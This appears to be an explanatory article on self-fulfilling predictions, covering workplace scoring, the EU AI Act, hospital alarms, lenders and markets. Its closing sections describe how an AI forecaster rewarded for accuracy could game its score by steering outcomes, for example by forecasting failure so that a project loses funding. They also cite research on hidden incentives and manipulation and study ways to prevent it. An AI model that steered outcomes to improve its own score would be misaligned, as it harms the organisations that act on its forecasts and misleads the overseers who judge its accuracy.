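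The model was also weak. Its accuracy was 62 percent, but always predicting the middle of the three ranges would have done better, since about 70 percent of the earlier decisions fell there. The participants learned that the model was 85 percent better than a random guess, which would be right 33 percent of the time, and that comparison made it sound more accurate than it was. Employees can misread a vendor's claims in the same way.

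### Believing in a predictor

People may change their behavior without seeing any score, as long as they believe someone can predict them. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from philosophy. A player can take only a closed box, which contains either $3 or nothing, or take both the closed box and a second box that contains $1. The closed box contains $3 only if an AI has predicted that the player will take it alone. Its contents are fixed before the player chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more.

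In the first study, 41 percent gave up the sure dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the corresponding shares were 42 to 45 percent, compared with 15 percent. Across both studies, belief in an AI predictor multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). No AI had made any predictions, and participants trusted the supposed predictor without knowing anything about its accuracy.

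Naito and Shirado think people treat the prediction and their own choice as two views of the same thing, "what I will do", and so feel that choosing one box makes the $3 appear. People who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, so ignorance of AI does not seem to explain the effect. Human predictors had a similar effect. In imagined situations, including a job interview, people made the equivalent choice in 27 percent of cases when an AI had predicted their behavior, 37 percent when a human expert had, and 11 percent when nobody had.

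In a final study, people played five rounds against a program that always predicted they would take both boxes. Its accuracy rose from 48.5 percent in the first round to 69.3 percent in the last, although the program did not learn. Naito and Shirado call this self-fulfilling, and it is, but players who kept finding the closed box empty also had an ordinary reason to take the dollar in the other box. More surprisingly, 31 percent still refused the dollar in the last round.

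### From the laboratory to the firm

These experiments show that a prediction can change the behavior of the person it is about, but the direction of the change differs between them. The size of the effects is also unlikely to carry over to a firm. The participants were strangers making one or a few choices for small sums, while employees have contracts, colleagues and a reputation to protect, and get other evidence about their work every week. Naito and Shirado say they do not claim that their result extends directly to such settings. Bauer and Gill expect larger effects where people have more freedom to change the behavior being predicted. An employee who learns of a low score may stop volunteering for difficult projects, even if she keeps working.

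Other differences could make the effects stronger at work. A score can determine someone's pay or training, which gives her a practical reason to respond to it. She may also try to raise the score itself, as applicants do with credit scores. An associate in the Commission's law firm could answer emails faster without serving clients any better, a case of Goodhart's law.

None of these studies isolates either loop for a scoring system that an employer uses. Bauer and Gill considered a field test close to impracticable, partly because a real model gives each person only one score, so nobody can see how she would have responded to another. But an employer could score everyone, hide the scores from a randomly chosen half of its managers, and compare resignations among employees with the same score. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the resignation rate from 20 to 25 percent,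 it would need about 1,100 high-risk employees in each half, and more than that because it would be randomizing whole teams rather than individuals. Only a large company could do this alone. The same method would measure the second loop if the employer showed only some employees their own scores.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classes many staff-scoring systems as "high-risk," the category with the strictest rules short of a ban. It covers systems used to recruit workers, to decide on promotion, dismissal and other terms of work, to allocate tasks by behavior or personality, and to monitor or evaluate workers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*, these systems are classed as high-risk because they can appreciably affect careers, livelihoods and workers' rights.

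The list doesn't name forecasts of resignations, but such a forecast would fall within the category if the employer meant to use it for one of these decisions. A system can still fall within the category when a manager makes the final decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, that depends on whether the output materially influences the decision (DLA Piper, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The Act exempts listed systems that perform minor tasks, such as compiling attendance records, unless they profile people (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter III*). Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that profiling includes any automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, which seems to cover most scores for individual employees.

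The Commission excludes from the category tools that assess employees' progress in voluntary training and show the results only to those employees. Such tools could still cause a feedback loop. In Bauer and Gill's experiment, predictions changed people's behavior even when the other player had not seen the predictions.

The Act also has a clause on feedback loops, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Developers must do all they can to keep possibly biased outputs from influencing the system's later inputs, and must address any loops that remain. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group. If the developer retrains it on its own output, the bias can grow.

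The clause fits that example well but the training example badly. A forecast that 45 percent of untrained employees will leave is correct once the manager has withheld the training, so a developer could argue that it is not biased. It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if it learns nothing in use but the vendor replaces it every year with one trained on newer data. The duty falls on the developer, but it is the employer who knows what its managers did with the scores. Article 15 separately requires developers to declare accuracy figures for their systems, which self-fulfilling predictions can inflate.

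Employers will have to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. This gives workers a chance to object, but Naito and Shirado's results suggest that the announcement itself could affect behavior. Bauer and Gill, who do not argue against disclosure, suggest letting people correct the data before the model scores them, making clear that a score is only a probability, and having managers explain why they went against a score.

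None of these duties binds employers or developers yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). But the Act's ban on systems that infer emotions at work has applied since February 2025. Clifford Chance's *What does the EU AI Act mean for employers?* (2024) describes the ban as subject to limited exceptions.

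Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A developer that follows them can presume that it complies with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on how developers manage quality, had appeared by then. The others were still in preparation.

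## Several predictive systems acting on the same people

A hospital may run separate alarms for sepsis, kidney injury and death on the same patient, and a person who applies to three banks gets three credit scores. Acting on one of these predictions can change the outcomes that the other models predict and later train on. A model that works well alone can therefore fail when used alongside others.

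### Three scenarios in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated such effects using real records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. When a model correctly predicted a death or a kidney injury, the researchers assumed that doctors prevented it in a fixed share of cases, and they changed the records to match. They tried shares from 5 to 75 percent. They also assumed that doctors neglected some of the patients a model had cleared, so that 1 percent of those patients did worse than they otherwise would have.

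In the first scenario, a hospital retrains a model that predicts death. The researchers split the Boston records into ten periods, trained the model on one period, used it in the next, and retrained it on the changed records. Each time, they set the alarm to flag 90 percent of the patients who died and measured its *specificity*, the share of survivors who did not set it off.

In the second, the hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury and later builds one that predicts death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the later model's training data, 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury, so preventing the injury could also prevent the death. In the third, both models run at once.

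| Scenario | Assumption | Measure | Without the models' influence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the death model once | 5% of predicted deaths prevented | Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Building a death model after a kidney model | 5% of predicted injuries prevented | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Building a death model after a kidney model | 50% of predicted injuries prevented | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.54 |
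| Running both, kidney model | Doctors act on 75% of correct warnings | Effective accuracy | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Running both, death model | Doctors act on 75% of correct warnings | Effective accuracy | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The first loss is large for such a small effect on patients. The model would raise a false alarm for 73 of every 100 survivors instead of 56. The AUC also fell, from 0.82 to 0.74. The losses leveled off after two or three rounds of retraining. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, which summarizes the version published in 2023, reports that the model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity. Those percentages are relative, so the 39 percent is the fall from 0.44 to 0.27.

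The assumption about neglect may explain part of it. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients die and the alarm catches 900 of them. Preventing 5 percent of those 900 deaths changes 45 records from death to survival. The alarm also stays silent for 3,960 of the survivors, and if 1 percent of them die of neglect, about 40 records change the other way, so the model saves only about five lives on balance. Those 40 patients had looked safe, so a retrained alarm that must catch 90 percent of deaths has to go off for many more people who resemble them. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining damages a model even with little or no neglect, but the figures in the table include neglect.

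In the second scenario, a 5 percent rate prevented only 18 of the 1,074 deaths. Even at 50 percent, the AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. The damage is also easy to miss because the analysts who build the new model may not know that a kidney alarm was running when doctors treated the patients in their data.

The result of the third scenario follows almost directly from the researchers' assumption that when doctors act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes enough to make the other model's prediction invalid. They counted invalid predictions as failures. Out of 23,053 predictions, 5,841 (25 percent) for kidney injury and 6,962 (30 percent) for death became invalid, and effective accuracy fell by nearly the same proportions. In practice, treating a patient's kidneys might leave the forecast of death roughly right. The number of invalid predictions also depends heavily on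 how often doctors act. When they acted on 10 percent of correct warnings, only 118 predictions for kidney injury and 141 for death became invalid.

Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies for the first two scenarios. They either told the model which patients had their care changed by a prediction or dropped those patients from the training data. Neither remedy fully restored accuracy. Models relied too much on the added information, while dropping patients left fewer examples of the outcome to learn from. Both remedies also require a record of which predictions doctors acted on. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start keeping such a record promptly.

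*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes another option, which is to hide a model's output for a few randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. This becomes harder to justify once doctors rely on the model. A hospital with several models would also have to hide each model's output independently, because a patient whose sepsis score is hidden may still get treatment prompted by the kidney alarm.

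Evidence from real hospitals remains limited. Nobody retrained the four hospital models that Kopanitsa tracked, so that study could not test the first scenario. ACP Internist mentions a hospital that temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19. The cause was a sudden change in patients and care, which can worsen a model's performance without any feedback.

### Two models that retrain on each other's effects

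The retraining equation for a single lender extends easily to two. Suppose banks A and B lend to the same borrower and each forecasts its own dollar loss. As with the single lender, a higher forecast at A raises A's own losses through the interest rate. A higher forecast at B raises them too, because a borrower who pays more to B has less left for A. Each bank has feedback of 0.6 on itself and 0.5 on the other:

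A's next forecast = 100 + 0.6 × A's forecast + 0.5 × B's forecast

B's next forecast = 100 + 0.5 × A's forecast + 0.6 × B's forecast

Without B, A's forecast would settle at 100 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $250, and B's would settle at the same amount without A. When both systems operate, their forecasts keep rising. If both start at $100, they go to $210, $331 and then $464, with each increase 1.1 times the one before.

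The 1.1 is an *eigenvalue*. Some patterns of change keep their shape from one round to the next and only grow or shrink, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which they do so. Here there are two such patterns. If both forecasts rise by $1, both next forecasts rise by $0.60 + $0.50 = $1.10. If A's rises by $1 and B's falls by $1, A's next forecast rises by only $0.60 − $0.50 = $0.10, and B's falls by the same amount.

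Every other change is a mix of the two. If A raises its forecast by $10 while B does nothing, the shared part is a $5 rise for both, and the opposed part is a further $5 rise for A and a $5 fall for B. After one round the shared part has grown to $5.50 and the opposed part has shrunk to $0.50, so A's next forecast is $6 higher and B's is $5 higher. The shared part keeps growing in later rounds, while the difference between the banks soon disappears. Hardt proves that linear retraining of this kind settles from every starting point if and only if all the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value.

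The runaway in this example requires influence in both directions. If B affected A but A had no effect on B, both eigenvalues would be 0.6. B would settle at $250 and A at $562.50, which is more than A would lose alone but still finite. The researchers simulated the second hospital scenario as one-way, with the kidney model changing the death model's data but not the reverse. Vaid and colleagues note that real influence could run both ways, since closer monitoring of a patient at risk of death may also prevent a kidney injury.

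Competition can produce a different runaway. Suppose a high rate at B drives its good customers to A, so that the cross-effect is −0.5 instead of 0.5. The eigenvalues are still 1.1 and 0.1, but they have swapped patterns, so the gap between the banks' forecasts now grows by a tenth each round. One bank forecasts ever larger losses and the other ever smaller ones.

Weak influences can also add up. If each bank has feedback of 0.6 on itself but only 0.1 on every other bank, the largest eigenvalue is 0.9 with four banks, 1.0 with five and 1.1 with six. A market could therefore become unstable when one more bank enters, even if no existing bank changes its method.

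Neither bank can see the problem in its own records. A single lender can measure its feedback by comparing its last two changes in forecast, but if either bank does this here, it will get 121 ÷ 110 = 1.1 and wrongly conclude that its own model is causing a runaway. To find the true figure of 0.6, it would need the other bank to stop updating its model for a few rounds.

Retraining in turns would not fix the instability. If A retrains until its forecast settles while B's stays at $100, A's forecast reaches $375. B then retrains and reaches $719, and A reaches $1,148 on its next turn. A penalty that pulls forecasts toward zero does stabilize them, and it needs to be only slightly above 0.1 if both banks use it. If only one bank uses it, a penalty above 0.225 is enough. With a penalty of 0.5 at A and none at B, the forecasts settle at $818 and $1,273, but both banks still lose far more than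 either would have lost alone.

### When a group of firms settles

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, prove a general version for any number of firms. Their theorem starts from the ratio in the single-lender result, sensitivity × smoothness ÷ strong convexity. Sensitivity now measures how far one firm's data move when any of the firms change their models. If r₁ is the ratio for the first firm, r₂ for the second, and so on, the condition for firms whose losses depend directly only on their own models is

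√(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) < 1

When the condition holds, there is exactly one stable combination of models, and each round of joint retraining multiplies the distance from it by at most the left side. In the two-bank example, each ratio is √(0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.78. The left side is then 1.10, so the theorem offers no guarantee, and the banks' models do diverge under repeated retraining.

Firms that fail the condition can still settle. For example, three banks in three countries that share no borrowers and each have feedback of 0.6 will all settle, yet they fail the condition because its left side is 1.04. The condition gets harder to meet as firms are added, whether or not they affect each other.

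*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (November 2026 version) removes the condition entirely, but the stability it establishes is weaker. Every firm must use a *no-regret* algorithm, one whose average loss over time ends up almost as low as that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Fitting to all past data, instead of only the latest round, qualifies if the loss is sufficiently curved. The stable result is a random mix of all the models the firms have deployed. To use it, the firms would have to draw one past date at random and all go back to the models they used on that date, which rivals would rarely agree to do.

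Stability of this kind also doesn't prevent the banks' losses from growing. Suppose both banks cap their forecasts at $1,000. They reach the cap in the seventh round if they retrain on the latest data, or after about 240 rounds if they fit to all past data. At the cap, each bank actually loses $1,200, but the result is stable because no permitted forecast fits better.

Narang and colleagues leave open, in general, whether a stable result is good for the firms. A firm that only retrains ignores how its own model shifts the data. If every firm took this into account and none could do better by changing its model alone, they would be at a *Nash equilibrium*. The researchers compared the stable result with the Nash equilibrium in a simulation of Uber and Lyft setting prices at eleven locations in Boston. They used real ride data but assumed that a 50 percent price increase would cut demand by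 75 percent.

With simple retraining, the two companies' combined score, which is roughly their revenue, reached 83 percent of the best they could have achieved by setting prices together. At the Nash equilibrium, it reached 90 percent. Narang and colleagues call the joint best the "social optimum", but it counts only the two companies. When both companies modeled the effect of prices on demand instead of ignoring it, most locations had higher prices, less demand and more revenue, so passengers might prefer companies that ignore the effect.

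### Many traders using one formula

Feedback can also build up when many people use the same model. The best-known case is the Black-Scholes formula of 1973, which gives a price for an option, a contract that lets its owner buy or sell a share at a fixed price. The only input that is hard to look up is the share's *volatility*, or how much its price moves. The other inputs are the share's current price, the fixed price, the time left before the option expires, and the interest rate.

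In 2003 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued that option prices in Chicago had moved toward the formula because traders used it. Traders who bought options that were underpriced by the formula and sold those that were overpriced would push prices toward the formula's values. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) calls this the canonical demonstration of a model that "made itself true". It also describes MacKenzie's three levels of influence. At the weakest level, people merely use a model. At the next, using it changes their behavior. At the strongest, which he named *Barnesian* after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the model makes the world more like it, as a self-fulfilling prediction does.

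Prices could have moved toward the formula for other reasons. Trading became cheaper and borrowing easier, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumptions, and MacKenzie and Millo included such changes in their account. Competition might also have removed the same mispricings if traders had used another method. A good fit to a single option's price is weak evidence, since a trader can always pick the volatility that reproduces it. A stricter test is whether one volatility fits all the options on the same share with the same expiry date.

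Index options failed that test after the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6 percent in a day. Since then, traders have paid more for protection against large falls than the formula gives at the volatility that fits other options. The formula gives a higher price when volatility is higher. For an option to sell a $100 share for $80 a year from now, with no interest, it gives $1.19 at 20 percent volatility and $3.53 at 30 percent. Traders still use the formula to quote prices, but they enter a different volatility for each fixed price.

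The formula's own users may have contributed to the crash. *Portfolio insurance* was a technique based on option theory, in which a fund copied the effect of a protective option by selling as the market fell. The calculation assumed that the fund's sales would not affect prices. That is reasonable for one fund but not for many. Suppose bad news alone would lower prices by 5 percent, and each insured fund's selling adds 0.05 points to every one-point fall. The total fall is then

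5 ÷ (1 − 0.05 × number of funds)

Prices fall by 5.3 percent with one fund, 10 percent with ten, and 25 percent with sixteen. These numbers are invented, and economists still dispute how large the real effect was. Prices also fell sharply that month in countries where portfolio insurance was rare, and insured funds owned only a small part of the US market. But those funds sold within a few hours, and other investors who did not know that a formula had prompted the sales could have mistaken them for a sign of bad news.

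Even if portfolio insurance caused much of the crash, it may not be why the formula stopped fitting. The formula assumes that prices move without sudden jumps. Traders who had just seen a jump had good reason to pay more for protection, whatever had caused it.

### When the most accurate forecaster becomes the worse one

Buyers usually judge a forecasting model by how well it did on past data. In *Algometrics*, Schmitt (2026) shows that choosing this way can lead them to the wrong model once enough people act on its forecasts. His result is a theorem about a simple model of a market, and he does not present it as a description of a real market.

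In his example, a signal predicts how much a price will change, apart from random noise. A bold model forecasts the full signal, and a cautious one forecasts a quarter of it. When traders act on a forecast, their trades push the price change in the opposite direction:

price change = signal − 1.35 × adoption × forecast + noise

Adoption runs from zero, when nobody acts on the forecasts, to one. The errors below are average squared errors, and 0.25 of each comes from the noise. Each column assumes that traders adopt only that column's model.

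| Adoption | Error of the bold model | Error of the cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| about 44% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 2.07 | 0.42 |

The bold model is as accurate as possible on past data. At full adoption, it forecasts a change of 1 when the signal is 1, but the resulting trades make the actual change −0.35 on average. The cautious model forecasts 0.25 in the same situation, and the actual change is 0.66. Its error falls as adoption rises because its users' trades push the price change down toward a forecast that used to be too low.

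Schmitt compares models that stay fixed. Retraining the bold model would help at moderate adoption but fail if the model became too popular. At 44 percent adoption, it would settle on a forecast of about 0.63 times the signal, with no error beyond the noise. The feedback strength is −1.35 times adoption, so the forecasts would swing back and forth by growing amounts above 74 percent adoption. At full adoption, they would go from 1 to −0.35 to 1.47 times the signal.

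Schmitt notes that in real markets, published patterns in share prices tend to lose predictive power once they are widely known, and that in August 2007 many funds that traded on similar signals lost money at the same time. Crowding could explain both, but some published patterns may have been chance findings that would have faded anyway.

He also proves that no amount of data from before anyone acted on a model can show how strongly prices will respond. A fund could measure the response by randomly varying the size of its trades. To predict how accurate its forecasts will be, it would also have to know how many other funds will act on similar forecasts, which it can't learn from its own trades.

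## AI forecasters rewarded for being right

An AI system rewarded for accuracy could pick whichever forecast makes the outcome easiest to predict. By contrast, a bank that retrains its loan-default model changes what happens to borrowers only as a side effect, because each new version is just fitted to the latest loans.

Suppose a company asks an AI system how likely a project is to succeed, and gives the project more money the higher the forecast. If the system forecasts q, the project succeeds with probability

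R(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

Only a forecast of 50 percent comes true. It also has the largest error.

| Forecast | Chance of success | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

A system that minimizes error would forecast either 0 or 100 percent. Both forecasts have the same error, so the score does not favor saving the project over killing it. A small change can make the score favor killing it. If the chance of success were two points lower at every forecast, the error would be 0.08 for a forecast of 0 and 0.12 for a forecast of 100 percent. The system would then forecast 0 and kill a project that had an 88 percent chance of succeeding with full funding.

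This pull to the extremes depends on the feedback strength, which is the slope of the response. If R(q) = a + bq, then

average squared error = a + (b − 2a)q + (1 − 2b)q²

When the slope b is below one half, the last term is positive and the error curve opens upward, so its lowest point can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. When b is above one half, the curve opens downward, so the error is always lowest at either 0 or 100 percent.

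Weaker feedback still distorts the forecast. Suppose a forecast of q leads to a success rate of R(q) = 0.36 + 0.4q. A forecast of 60 percent would come true, but the average squared error is smallest at a forecast of 80 percent, which leads to 68 percent of projects succeeding. Unless the best-scoring forecast is 0 or 100 percent, it differs from the actual success rate by the slope times the forecast's distance from 50 percent, here 0.4 × 30 = 12 points.

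Developers usually train language models with a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes so heavily that a forecast of exactly 0 is never worth the risk. In the original example, the best forecasts under this score are about 4 and 96 percent. When the forecast is 4 percent, the company still gives the project too little money, and 13 percent of such projects succeed.

### Learning, steering and power

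Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error into two parts:

error in use = error on current data + change in error because the data respond

A model can lower the first part by learning and the second by steering. Suppose an AI system has been forecasting a 50 percent chance of success for each project, and half the projects have succeeded. A forecast of 0 would have had an error of 0.5 on those projects, twice that of the old forecast. But if the system starts forecasting 0 and the company acts on it, only 10 percent of projects succeed and the error falls to 0.1. Steering accounts for that drop of 0.4. A manager who saw only the final figure would think the system had become much better at judging projects.

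How much a forecaster can gain this way depends on how far it can move outcomes. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by changing its algorithm. Starting from a forecast of 50 percent, the AI system can move a project's chance of success by 40 points, so its power is 0.4. Because one project's outcome can change its squared error by at most 1, steering can lower the average squared error by at most 0.4. Hardt and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind, showing that a firm with little power can do hardly any better than fit its existing data well.

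In one model of a market, a monopoly can have a lot of power, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none. A company that consults a single AI forecaster on every project gives that forecaster something like a monopoly.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured performative power in online search. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and over five months it recorded about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 percent, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added ads or shopping boxes, the loss reached 66 percent. A search ranking is partly a forecast of what people will click, so some of its apparent accuracy comes from its own effect on their clicks.

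The experiment grew out of an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The experiment found large effects, but only on the immediate clicks of a small group of volunteers. It does not show whether rankings change what people want over months, or whether Google's system uses its power to become more accurate.

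### How training could produce steering

No company would set out to build a forecaster that kills projects to improve its score. The worry is that training could produce one by accident, which requires three things:

1. The system's forecasts influence the outcomes.
2. Training or selection rewards the system for outcomes that its own forecasts have influenced.
3. The learning process finds a way to exploit this.

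When an organization acts on a forecast, it lets the forecast influence events, and it has more reason to do so as AI forecasts improve. They have improved quickly. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had come first and second in that year's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest also open to people. On a separate set of questions, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* found that ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, too little to rule out chance. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. But contest entries have little effect on events, so these results are weaker evidence of accuracy when people act on the forecasts.

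The reward is less obvious, since developers rarely train a model directly on the effects of its own forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several indirect ways a system could still come to steer outcomes. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition between systems might favor those that steer. A system trained only on historical data might also behave differently in use if it detects that its forecasts affect outcomes.

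Of the ways a forecaster can come to steer outcomes, competition requires the least sophistication from the AI. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a forecasting system on different projects and keeps the one with the smallest error. A version that tends to forecast close to zero will beat one that forecasts 50 percent. Neither version has a plan, and ordinary training could have produced both, but the company selects for steering when it compares their results in use.

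### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods lead systems to exploit such opportunities to steer. They call an incentive *hidden* if steering would improve a system's performance but the system learns as if it wouldn't. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the measure of performance stays the same.

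In their simplest test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The system can therefore accept a larger error now in return for a smaller one later.

Systems with ordinary training almost always predicted zero. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. With large populations, the surviving copies often made the exaggerated prediction, because their own predictions had created easier rounds for them.

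Rewarding only immediate results did not always prevent this. In a second test, a system that was supposed to consider only the current reward chose each round between a selfish move, which gave a larger reward immediately, and a cooperative move, which raised its reward in the next round. In three runs out of five, a system trained with one common learning method, with no population of copies, still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. The system tended to repeat its moves, so the reward for cooperating in one round often arrived when it was cooperating again in the next, and the method credited that reward to the later move.

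The third experiment simulated a news site whose system predicted which articles users would click. Krueger and colleagues assumed that seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users come back less often when the top article does not interest them. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60 percent accurate. Because the simulation was built so that articles change interests, it can only show that the training method made the change larger.

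They also tried moving each copy to a different simulated environment after every step, so it could not benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely solved the problem in the two small tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

These systems were tiny compared with the language models that now make forecasts. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading language models in 13,590 scenarios, from negotiations to office-style tasks that a model carries out alone. They ranked the models by how often each one manipulated others, and the rankings in different settings were almost unrelated (average correlation 0.055). A model that behaves well in negotiations may therefore not behave well as a forecaster. The study did not test forecasts that change their own outcomes.

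In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could train copies of one language model on simulated projects. They would score half of the copies on outcomes that their forecasts had influenced and the other half on outcomes fixed in advance. If only the first group moved toward extreme forecasts on new projects, training would have taught those copies to steer outcomes.

### Training on the past

Ordinary training on past data does not reward steering, because no forecast can change an event that is already over. For example, in the February 2025 paper *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, a language model made several forecasts for questions whose answers were already known, taken from Polymarket, a site for betting on future events. The model then learned to favor the reasoning behind the better forecasts. In the project example, a model trained this way on finished projects,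 half of which succeeded, would learn to forecast 50 percent, because forecasting 0 would double its error.

Retraining on newer projects would not by itself lead to steering either. If the model first forecast a 60 percent success rate, 58 percent of projects would succeed. The next version would then forecast 58 percent, the one after that 56.4 percent, and so on toward 50 percent. Retraining fits each version to the latest outcomes without accounting for how the new forecast will change them, so the forecasts move toward the one that comes true instead of the one with the smallest error.

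*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety argument on training a predictor on a fixed set of data and never choosing between versions by how well they did in use. Developers who later observe the effects of its forecasts may add those observations as ordinary records to the data for a new training run. The predictor can still learn how people respond to forecasts, including its own, but training doesn't reward it for causing one response instead of another.

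Their design also separates making forecasts from choosing among them. When any of several forecasts would come true if made, a separate program picks one by rules that people can inspect. In a bank run, for example, the rules could favor the forecast that depositors will leave their money in the bank.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor. In words,

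chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ share of dangerous ones among predictors with similar error × how much training can raise that share

They argue that the share of dangerous predictors is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that nothing about training should raise it by much. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training raised that share a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a thousand. But the theorem doesn't establish either number. The paper describes requirements for a system that nobody has fully built yet, and it does not settle what happens when several predictors interact.

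Hudson's point about historical data is the hardest to answer. When outcomes are fixed, a system that reports what it expects and a system that picks the best-scoring forecast give the same answers, so good training results don't show which kind of system was trained. Bengio and colleagues reply that few of the possible predictors would steer outcomes harmfully, which is plausible but untested. A company can more easily violate the other condition without noticing, by comparing versions of a system on live results and keeping the one that scores best.

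### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, proposes a way to keep scoring a system on new events without rewarding it for influencing them. A random device occasionally hides the forecast from everyone, and the developers score the system only on those occasions. A hidden forecast cannot affect the outcome, so the system scores best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

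Suppose the company gives medium funding to any project whose forecast is hidden, and 40 percent of these projects succeed. The system then learns to forecast 40 percent. When the company sees this forecast, it adjusts the funding, and the true chance of success becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 42 percent. The forecast is then slightly too low, but it is accurate for projects with medium funding.

The main drawback of scoring only hidden forecasts is that it yields little data. A company that hides one forecast in a hundred needs 5,000 projects to get 50 scores. It must also be willing to decide without the forecast when a lot is at stake. If it uses several AI systems, it has to hide all their forecasts for the same project.

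### Changing the score

Squared error and the logarithmic score are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. This guarantee assumes that forecasts do not affect outcomes. As *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and John McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

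In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that when a forecast can affect the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes gives a better score to a forecast that won't come true than to the only one that would. They also prove that if the way outcomes respond to the forecast is smooth and drawn at random in a suitably varied way, the best-scoring forecast almost never comes true, apart from forecasts that rule out some outcome entirely.

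For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can make the forecast's error as small as one likes. Under squared error, the forecast misses by more the further it is from 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast, which keeps the miss the same size at every forecast. In the project example, such a rule can limit the miss to one percentage point, so that the system forecasts 55 percent, and 54 percent of projects succeed.

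But under that rule, the same small mistake lowers the forecaster's reward about 3,000 times as much at 60 percent as at 50 percent. A model trained with it would learn to forecast well near the top of the range and poorly everywhere else. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a tight limit penalizes the same mistake very unevenly across the range. When any of several forecasts would come true if made, their rule also favors the highest or the lowest, even if another would be better for the organization.

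*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents another simple class of scoring rules that removes the reward for manipulation, in a model that includes audits, but it also covers only yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a question has three or more outcomes, such as a project succeeding, failing or running late, no proper scoring rule can make the forecast's error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. In their simulations with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was often several percentage points off.

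### A separate forecast for each action

The company could also ask for predictions under intervention, with one forecast of success if it funds the project and another if it does not. The forecast affects the project only through the company's decision, so a forecast that assumes a decision can't change its own outcome, though it can still influence which decision the company makes.

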